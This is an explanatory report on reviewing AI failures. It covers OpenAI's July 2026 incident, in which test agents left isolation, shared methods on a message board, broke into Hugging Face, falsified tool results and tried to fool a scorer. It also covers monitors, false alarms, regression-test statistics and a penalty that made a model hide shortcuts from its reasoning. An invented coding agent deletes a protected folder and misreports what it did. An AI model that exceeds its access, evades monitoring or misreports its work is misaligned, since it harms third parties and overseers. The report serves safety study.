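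The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, their reports would include the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to conduct one. The draft's wording also favours explaining an incident as a single chain of events, an approach that Cook and Leveson criticise.

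California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. One example is a loss of control over a model that results in someone being injured.

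A false refund promise would not normally count under either law. For most failures that users encounter, the company decides for itself whether to write a review and whether to publish it.

### Whether reviews lead to repairs

Reviews often produce good plans that nobody completes. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of reviews at Google, say the most common fault is a lack of follow-up. On average, teams finished high-priority actions sooner than low-priority ones. But among the actions still open, those in the second-highest of four priority levels were almost as old as those in the lowest. A high priority seems to speed up work that teams can do, but not difficult repairs. The article does not report what share of actions teams complete overall.

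The way teams choose actions may be part of the problem. An article in ACM Queue describes review meetings that turn to repairs because the conversation has become tense or only ten minutes remain. Someone then asks how to make sure the failure never happens again. Actions chosen this way may be too ambitious to finish or fit only the last incident. Lunney and colleagues recommend closing actions that a team will never have time for, so they do not distract from the rest.

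There is less evidence on whether completing a review's action items prevents repeat incidents. Google describes an incident in which engineers retried a failed procedure for retiring some servers. The retry produced an empty list of machines, which the software treated as meaning every machine of that type, and it erased their disks worldwide. Users noticed only slightly slower service. Google says the repairs it made afterward made a similar incident three years later far smaller. That is plausible, since the repairs included new limits on automatic procedures, but no one can know how large the second incident would have been without them.

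Google also credits its review culture with reducing outages in general, but it offers no comparison with similar teams that did not write reviews, and it improved its testing and monitoring over the same years. Cook doubts that repairs always help, because each new safeguard makes a system more complex and can introduce new faults.

A single company would struggle to tell whether a repair worked by counting repeat failures. If a failure happens once a year on average, there is a 37% chance of a year without one even if the repair did nothing. By the rule of three, the company would need three years without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and few AI products stay the same for that long.

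## How early warnings were missed before OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates of these signs and some of the decisions that followed, so readers can separate the warnings nobody noticed from those that people noticed but did not act on.

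The agents were taking an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to see what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, also took part.

The incident is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, because production settings made such behaviour far rarer in a test the company built afterwards. But the response depended on alarms, people who could interpret them, and someone with the authority to stop the system, and every deployed system needs these too. A product can also fail through a rare combination of conditions. OpenAI explains this incident as one such combination, in which some tasks were impossible, the models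 kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own tasks.

### The signals and the decisions

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and some agents had internet access against the rules | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and moving through the network | The run did not need to stop |
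| July 5 | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken over an internal software store | Take the store offline, close the known weaknesses and rebuild it |
| July 7 | OpenAI does not say | The repairs were in place | Resume the evaluations |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
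| July 19 | OpenAI's responders | An evaluation was using internal access rights in unusual ways | Stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations | Block ExploitGym completely and prepare to tell the public |

The first message on the board dates from May 12. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not access, so it left a note in a software store shared by many agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

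OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, so any exchange between them, even a single harmless-looking request for a missing file, showed that the isolation had failed. The team that saw the messages in late May also saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether it told anyone.

The June 27 alert came from a security tool that had detected something scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, so the detection worked. OpenAI gives no reason for the responders' advice to let the run continue. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a test of hacking skills. They also did not know that the agents had gained administrator access to the software store the day before. Responders found evidence of this only on July 5.

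### Why the July repair did not last

By July 4, the agents were using the software store so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at that point that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the messages in May, and the on-call responders had described the board on June 27, but this information did not reach those leaders before the restart.

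The repair therefore addressed faulty software but not the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt store came online and set up a new message board later that day.

The leaders might have asked different questions if they had known about the board. A software fault explains how one agent gained access, but not why many separate agents were using the same methods, as one would expect if they were sharing them.

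### How OpenAI learned of its own role

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI treated the news as a possible threat to its own data.

The alert on July 19 was about a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

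The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about cancelling them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on the responders' list because they were stolen in the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own records.

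OpenAI was lucky that its agents had also attacked its own systems, because no alarm from the break-in at Hugging Face had led the company to the agents. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack through the address in its records, but by July 20, nine days had passed since the first break-in.

### Judging the decisions without hindsight

To avoid the hindsight that Cook warns about, it helps to ask whether each warning would have justified action if nothing had happened afterwards.

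The May 12 note would probably not pass this test on its own. The internet access that the team saw two weeks later would pass, because OpenAI had decided in advance that those agents should not have it. The same goes for the message board on June 27. The responders did not need to foresee an attack on another company to recognise that the agents had crossed a boundary OpenAI had set.

Whether staff should have stopped the run depends partly on how many similar alerts they handled. Suppose 50 such alerts came in over a summer and one preceded a break-in. Stopping the run each time would interrupt 49 harmless runs to prevent one serious incident, which seems reasonable. With 5,000 alerts, staff could not stop every run and would need a better way to identify the serious alerts. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one on June 27 stood out.

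OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" admits that the lack of one was a mistake.

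IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the response rather than the models. That reading fits the events of June 27 and July 5, but it fits July 11 to 13 less well because OpenAI had no alert about the break-in to respond to.

### The independent investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

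About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined anyway to help the group.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before July 7 | Dates and some decisions | Almost nothing |
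| OpenAI's response | Containment steps and planned changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Number of agents involved | No total | About 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack |
| Agents' reasoning | Descriptions, with almost no quotations | Many quotations, some of them paraphrased at OpenAI's request |
| Origins in training | Evidence that similar behaviour grew during training | Outside the agreed scope |
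| Limits of the evidence | Few | A detailed account |

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's summary largely agrees with METR but adds that the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

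A monitor that checks only for stolen answers could miss agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer.

The reports also seem to disagree about whether falsification affected the records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to falsify the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the cases it noticed were small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither report makes clear whether they do. Investigators who rely on an agent's transcript need to know whether the agent could have changed it.

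### What the investigators could not check

The only public account of who knew what inside OpenAI about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, and METR's report does not confirm it. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which includes the June 27 alert, but the agreed questions were about the agents, not the staff. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

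OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the text points out any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

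### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses models to read agents' chains of thought and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but was not running them on these evaluations.

There are good reasons to think such a system would have noticed something. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one commented that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking". There were also many of them. METR reports that over 50 agents were using the new board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor recognised each one with a probability of only 10%, and its errors were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be over 99%:

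1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

Similar agents probably lead to similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but a monitor would not need to be very accurate to catch one agent out of 50.

OpenAI's claim is weaker evidence of how well the system would work in a future incident. During its investigation, the company improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this one. OpenAI does not say whether the system it now uses includes those improvements. If it does, testing it on the same incident could overstate how well it would detect new ones. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen.

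OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. METR reports that the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them were behaving normally and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5%, staff would receive 100 false alerts. Checking them at half an hour each would take 50 hours, and the real warning could be near the end of the queue.

A monitor can also miss cases of a failure that investigators already know about, as METR found. Its investigators knew that agents had falsified tool results, so they had a model search every transcript for examples. The model missed several cases that the investigators later found themselves.

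A warning "more than a day" ahead may not have been early enough either. Agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal about 44 hours before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A warning 30 hours before the Hugging Face break-in would be consistent with OpenAI's claim but would have come too late for the Modal customer. OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the warning.

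An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The security tool alerted staff two weeks before the break-in, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules on when staff must pause a run.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This makes the new monitoring less dependable against agents that try to avoid it. It hardly affects the claim about July, because the agents involved then were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

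### Gaps in OpenAI's account

Critics said OpenAI's report lacked detail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it omits the prompt researchers gave the agents. It also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's review includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

Other commentators objected that the report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. The lack of the employees' reasoning is the more serious gap for anyone studying the response. Allspaw's interview method would start with the on-call staff's account of June 27. Without that account, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the staff misunderstood the alert, lacked the authority to stop the run or thought stopping it would cost too much. Clearer guidance might help in the first case but not the other two.

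OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and evaluation. In November, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed what the company had done since the incident, including publishing reports and strengthening safeguards. Boone's account of the list does not include a completed review.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The California Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it. The state still has to prove these allegations.

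OpenAI's own timeline shows that staff ignored one problem and missed another. They saw the message board on June 27 and let the run continue. From July 11 to 13, they did not know that the break-in was happening.

The claim that the attack was foreseeable is harder to assess. One of the three independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and described what was surprising about it. But someone could be surprised by the scale of the attack and still think agents with forbidden internet access were likely to misuse that access.

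The state also says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert on July 19 led it to stop the evaluation, and Hugging Face helped it make the connection to the attack the next day.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had more reason to take the June alert seriously if many of the 80 came before July, but the number is weak evidence of what the responders should have known if most came later or were minor. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

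The legal cases may produce the evidence that the published reports lack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages from late June could show why the on-call staff let the run continue and whether anyone disagreed.

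## Turning an incident into a repeatable test

Many incident reviews lead to a regression test, which checks whether a past failure has come back. For ordinary software, an engineer can often save the input that caused the fault and write down the correct output. Writing a regression test for an AI product takes more work, because the same input may cause a failure only once in 50 tries and the next failure may look a little different.

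In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space and tells it to keep a folder called "survey-2019". After 140 tool calls, the harness replaces the early conversation with a summary that shortens the instruction to "keep survey data". When the disk fills up again, the agent deletes the largest folders, including survey-2019, and reports that it removed only temporary files.

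### Finding the smallest case that still fails

The engineers first save everything the agent received before the deletion, including the system prompt, the summary, the recent tool results and the harness settings. They also copy the project's files, because the agent will act on them again. They restart the agent from the saved point 200 times in an isolated copy of the project, and it deletes the folder in eight runs. The measured failure rate is 4%, though the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%.

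Next, the engineers replace personal data such as client names and passwords with invented equivalents. The replacements should look realistic, because names like "folder1" could make the task easier or harder, or let the model detect that it is being tested. Replacing data is simpler in a single prompt than in a software project, where renaming one file can break others. The engineers therefore rerun the case to check that the model still fails about as often.

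Some companies cannot use the original conversation to reproduce a failure. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made its 2025 faults harder to reproduce.

The engineers then remove parts of the case to find out which ones matter. They might cut the first half of the remaining history, rerun the agent, and restore that half if the failure disappears. Each cut needs many runs. If the failure rate is still 4%, it takes about 75 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

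1 − 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95

One failure in 75 runs shows that the failure is still possible, but its rate may have changed. A case that fails only 1% of the time would also fail at least once in about half of all 75-run trials. The engineers should measure the rate again once they have finished cutting.

Suppose the system prompt, a five-line summary, an error message about the full disk and a dozen folders remain. Anthropic's engineers could reduce their compiler bug to a program with no language model in it, but this case has to include the model because its choice to delete the folder is part of the failure.

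### Covering the whole class of failure

If the test contained only this case, correcting one summary could be enough to pass it. So the engineers write variants of the case that change one feature at a time or several together.

| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Keep this folder", "don't touch this", "I still need these" |
| Place | The user's message, the summary, a note inside the folder |
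| Reason to delete | A full disk, a request to tidy up, a program that will not build |
| Way to lose the files | Deleting them, overwriting them, restoring an older version of the project |

All the combinations make 81 scenarios (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The engineers use 60 of them while working on a repair and keep the other 21 hidden until it is finished.

They also add cases in which the user does want a folder deleted. Without these, an agent that refused to delete anything would get a perfect score.

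Finally, they run the whole test on the version that caused the incident. If that version passes, the test isn't measuring the failure it was written for.

### Choosing a grader and checking it

A simple program can grade the deletions by comparing the protected files before and after each run. It doesn't need to interpret anything the agent wrote, and it also detects files that the agent emptied or overwrote.

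The agent's false report is harder to grade, because "I removed only temporary files" may be true in one run and false in another. The engineers could give a second model the report and a list of the changed files, ask it whether the report is true, and compare its answers with those of people who have read the same material. Two people should label some of the same runs independently, since the grader can't be expected to agree with both when they disagree with each other.

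The labels give the grader's recall and its false-alarm rate, which the engineers can use to correct the measured failure rate:

true rate ≈ (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the grader flags 2.5% of runs, catches 90% of false reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the corrected rate is about 1.7%:

(0.025 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) ≈ 0.017

The correction is only as accurate as the labels it uses. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest reports with no false alarms. It often takes less work for people to read every flagged run, which here would be 50 out of 2,000. That removes the false alarms but does not recover false reports that the grader missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a formal method for this problem, which calibrates an imperfect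 AI judge when a developer wants to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit.

### Setting a pass threshold

Suppose the company wants to release a version only if it loses protected files in fewer than 1% of runs. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would be enough evidence. But that requirement would also reject most versions with a 0.5% failure rate, which the company would be happy to release. More runs allow a fairer requirement, as the table shows.

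| Rule for passing | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 runs | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most 4 failures in 1,000 runs | 3% | 44% | over 99% |
| At most 12 failures in 2,000 runs | 4% | 79% | over 99% |

All three rules are about equally strict with a version at the 1% limit, but the longest test is much less likely to block a good version. Rerunning a failed test until it passes would defeat its purpose, because a version at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first test in one attempt but about a 23% chance of passing it at least once in five.

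The company must also decide whether a failed test blocks the release or only produces a warning. Failing this test should block the release because lost files may be impossible to recover, while failing a test for slightly long-winded answers should probably only produce a warning. Deciding before anyone has seen the results makes the decision easier to stick to.

False alarms matter more as a company collects tests. Suppose it has 40 tests that can each block a release, and each wrongly fails a good version 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, a good version will fail at least one of them about 87% of the time, and staff would soon get used to overriding them. The company can let only the tests for the most serious failures block a release, or require stronger statistical evidence before any test counts as failed.

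Developers can also set thresholds for stepping in during training, as OpenAI said it would after its July 2026 incident. Depending on how severe the misbehaviour is, the company will contain it immediately, correct it during the training run or correct it before the next one. It has not published the thresholds.

### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

A pass threshold applies to one version, but engineers also need to know whether a repair has made the agent better. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly:

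n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor of 7.85 comes from two common choices. One is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The other is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. If the old agent fails 2% of the time and the repair halves this:

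n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% failure | about 200 |
| 2% and 1% failure | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% failure | about 23,500 |
| 80% and 77% success | about 2,900 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, engineers need about ten times as many runs to detect that a repair has halved its rate. They need fewer runs if they choose test variants in which the system often fails, such as those with a vague instruction and a full disk. The results then show whether the repair helps in difficult cases, but not how often users will lose files.

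The difference in the last row is similar to the 3% drop that Anthropic measured when it tested the length limits in Claude Code's system prompt. Differences this small are easy to misread. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, reports that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often noise. By its statistical methods, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in a public ranking were not significant.

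Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some are easy or hard for both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the results question by question instead of comparing averages. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the versions differ.

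Suppose two versions succeed on 80% and 77% of tasks and get the same result on 90% of them. The first alone succeeds on 6.5% of tasks, and the second alone on 3.5%. If both versions run the same tasks, about 870 are enough to detect the difference, compared with 2,900 for each version if they run different tasks. But using the same tasks saves nothing if each run fails purely by chance, with the same probability on every task.

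Repeated runs of one scenario are also less informative than runs of different scenarios. If the engineers spread 2,300 runs over 60 scenarios and 2% fail, all 46 failures could come from three scenarios, which would make them weak evidence about the class of failure as a whole. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example in which collecting more answers to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, but extra answers cannot make up for too few questions.

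*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of plus or minus 1 percentage point would actually be plus or minus 1.7 to 2.5 points.

### Three tests that came from incidents

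The simplest public example is the check for unexpected characters that Anthropic added after the token corruption of August 2025. A program can scan an English answer for Thai or Chinese characters without human labels, as long as the prompt gives the model no good reason to use them. But the scan would miss the syntax errors that the same fault caused in code, and the two other faults at the time had different symptoms.

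Sycophancy is much harder to turn into a test. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but they were not part of its release process. After rolling back the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to that process, but it did not describe the prompts, the grader or the pass threshold.

A developer could avoid judging tone by asking the model the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and counting how often it agrees with the user both times. This test would detect a model that gives in to users on factual questions, but would probably miss one that encourages an angry user to act on impulse, which was among the more worrying effects of the update.

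The third example came from the July 2026 incident. OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt could reduce this behaviour more than 100-fold compared with the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

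The result is encouraging, but OpenAI gives neither the absolute rates nor the number of runs. The word "could" also suggests that a 100-fold reduction was not typical. If the rate without the production harness were 20%, for example, then by the rule of three it would take about 1,500 runs without a failure to show a 100-fold reduction. OpenAI also names the tested harness inconsistently, as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.

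The comparison changed the software around the model, so it is not evidence that the model itself improved. An employee who ran the same model without the production harness would lose the protection, as happened in July. Anyone reporting the result of such a test therefore needs to state which harness it used.

OpenAI also used the recorded incident to test a safeguard. Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permission before they run. OpenAI applied this mode to some of the agents' recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A company with the file-deleting agent could test a deletion guard in the same way, but would also need to run the guard on ordinary work to find out how often it interferes with harmless deletions.

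### How a passing test can mislead

A test may cover only the failure that prompted it. If all the scenarios involve folders, a perfect score gives little reason to think the agent won't delete a database table that the user wanted to keep. OpenAI's plan after July includes broader tests for unauthorised actions and deception, and audits for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing test covers.

Tests can also leak into training. If the engineers train the agent on the 60 scenarios, it may learn to protect anything called "survey-2019" without learning to follow such instructions in general. A team that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best score has also fitted the agent to the test a little, even if no scenario appeared in the training data. A large gap between the scores on the 60 known scenarios and the 21 hidden ones would suggest leakage. The team needs new hidden scenarios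 once it has used the current ones to choose between versions.

A repair can also remove the symptom and leave the cause in place. If the company blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent might overwrite them instead. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 similarly hid the compiler bug that surfaced the following August.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Google measured this effect after an accident in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was also mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

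| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A test that searched the reasoning for words about shortcuts would still have shown a great improvement.

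In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The cause of the rise in shortcuts is less clear. The model may have used more of them anyway as it learned which ones worked.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident.

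In the file-deletion example, a developer might penalise the agent for writing that it is about to delete a protected folder. The agent could then stop writing this but still delete the folder. Comparing the files before and after would still reveal the failure, because that check does not depend on what the agent writes.

### Letting AI agents make the repair

Once a failure has a reliable test, AI agents can look for a fix. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

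According to Anthropic, the agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On deception they closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could try about 150 methods and learn from each, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing the results.

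Agents that optimise a score this persistently will also exploit its weaknesses, so the study's tests had to meet strict requirements. The table shows how these requirements apply to the file-deletion example.

| Requirement | Equivalent for the file-deleting agent |
|---|---|
| Three to five different benchmarks for each failure | Separate scores for deleting, overwriting and restoring old versions |
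| A hidden benchmark, often from another setting | Database records instead of files |
| No significant loss of general ability | The agent still writes working code |
| No increase in refusals of harmless requests (larger models only) | The agent still deletes folders when asked |
| Room for improvement in the original score | The original agent fails often enough to measure |

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A repair that closed 60% of the gap for deleting, 60% for overwriting and nothing for restoring old versions would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

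The check on refusals was essential. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the top method scored 48 points but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 had increased refusals.

The checks on general ability were less sensitive. Each had 200 to 300 questions, so they could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed. The researchers acknowledge that these checks rule out a collapse in ability but do not show that ability is unchanged.

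The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 10 they created training data that copied a benchmark's format. The monitor that found these attempts read the agents' reasoning, so it might miss an agent that left its intentions out of that reasoning.

Luck can inflate the winning score even when nobody cheats. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Measuring the winner therefore requires a fresh test, and Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Petri tool for this. The chosen methods also reduced almost all the failures in that test.

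This approach does not yet suit rare failures. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks that had at least 25 separate scenarios and on which the original model scored below 0.9 out of 1. On a pass-or-fail test, the model would have to fail more than 10% of the time. The file-deleting agent fails in 2% of runs, so its developers would first have to find variants that make it fail more often. They would then need to measure separately whether the repair also reduced failures in ordinary use.

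## Rebuilding road incidents in simulation: driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars also turn incidents into tests. They can go further than most developers of chatbots or coding agents because a car's sensors record the scene around it, so engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, change it and run it again. The best public evidence comes from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

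### From a sensor log to a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Recover the log. It contains camera images, distances from lidar (a sensor that scans with laser pulses), the software's decisions, and the versions of the software and map.
2. Reconstruct the scene. Engineers work out where every vehicle and person was at each moment, including any that the car's software lost or misidentified.
3. Replay the scene with the software that was driving, which should fail again, and then with the corrected software.
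4. Vary the speeds, positions and timing. Ten values of each give 1,000 versions of the scene.
5. Add the whole set to the tests that every new software version must pass.

The third step is difficult. If the corrected software brakes a second earlier, the car leaves its recorded path, and the log no longer shows what its cameras would have seen. The simulator then has to generate new sensor data and model how other people would have reacted. Replays of chatbot conversations have a similar problem after the first new reply.

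Engineers can give the driving software the location of every object instead of generating images. This is faster, but it cannot reproduce an incident in which the car misread the scene, as a Cruise car did in 2023.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company investigated that incident by searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations of similar circumstances to find out when the fault could recur. The work took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. Cruise concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It did not publish how many simulations it ran or how it made the estimate.

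### Why driving alone cannot settle safety

Operators need simulation partly because fatal crashes are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, depending on the reliability claim being tested.

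*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the best-known figure. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same result:

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reliably showing that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate is safer than human drivers would take more than 10 billion miles.

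In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety. Fleets are now much larger. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that a federal investigation covers 2,895 Waymo cars, nearly three quarters of those the company owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in just under two years.

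Even that distance would not settle the question. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation and notes that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. But operators change their software far more often than every two years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

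### The Cruise collision of October 2023

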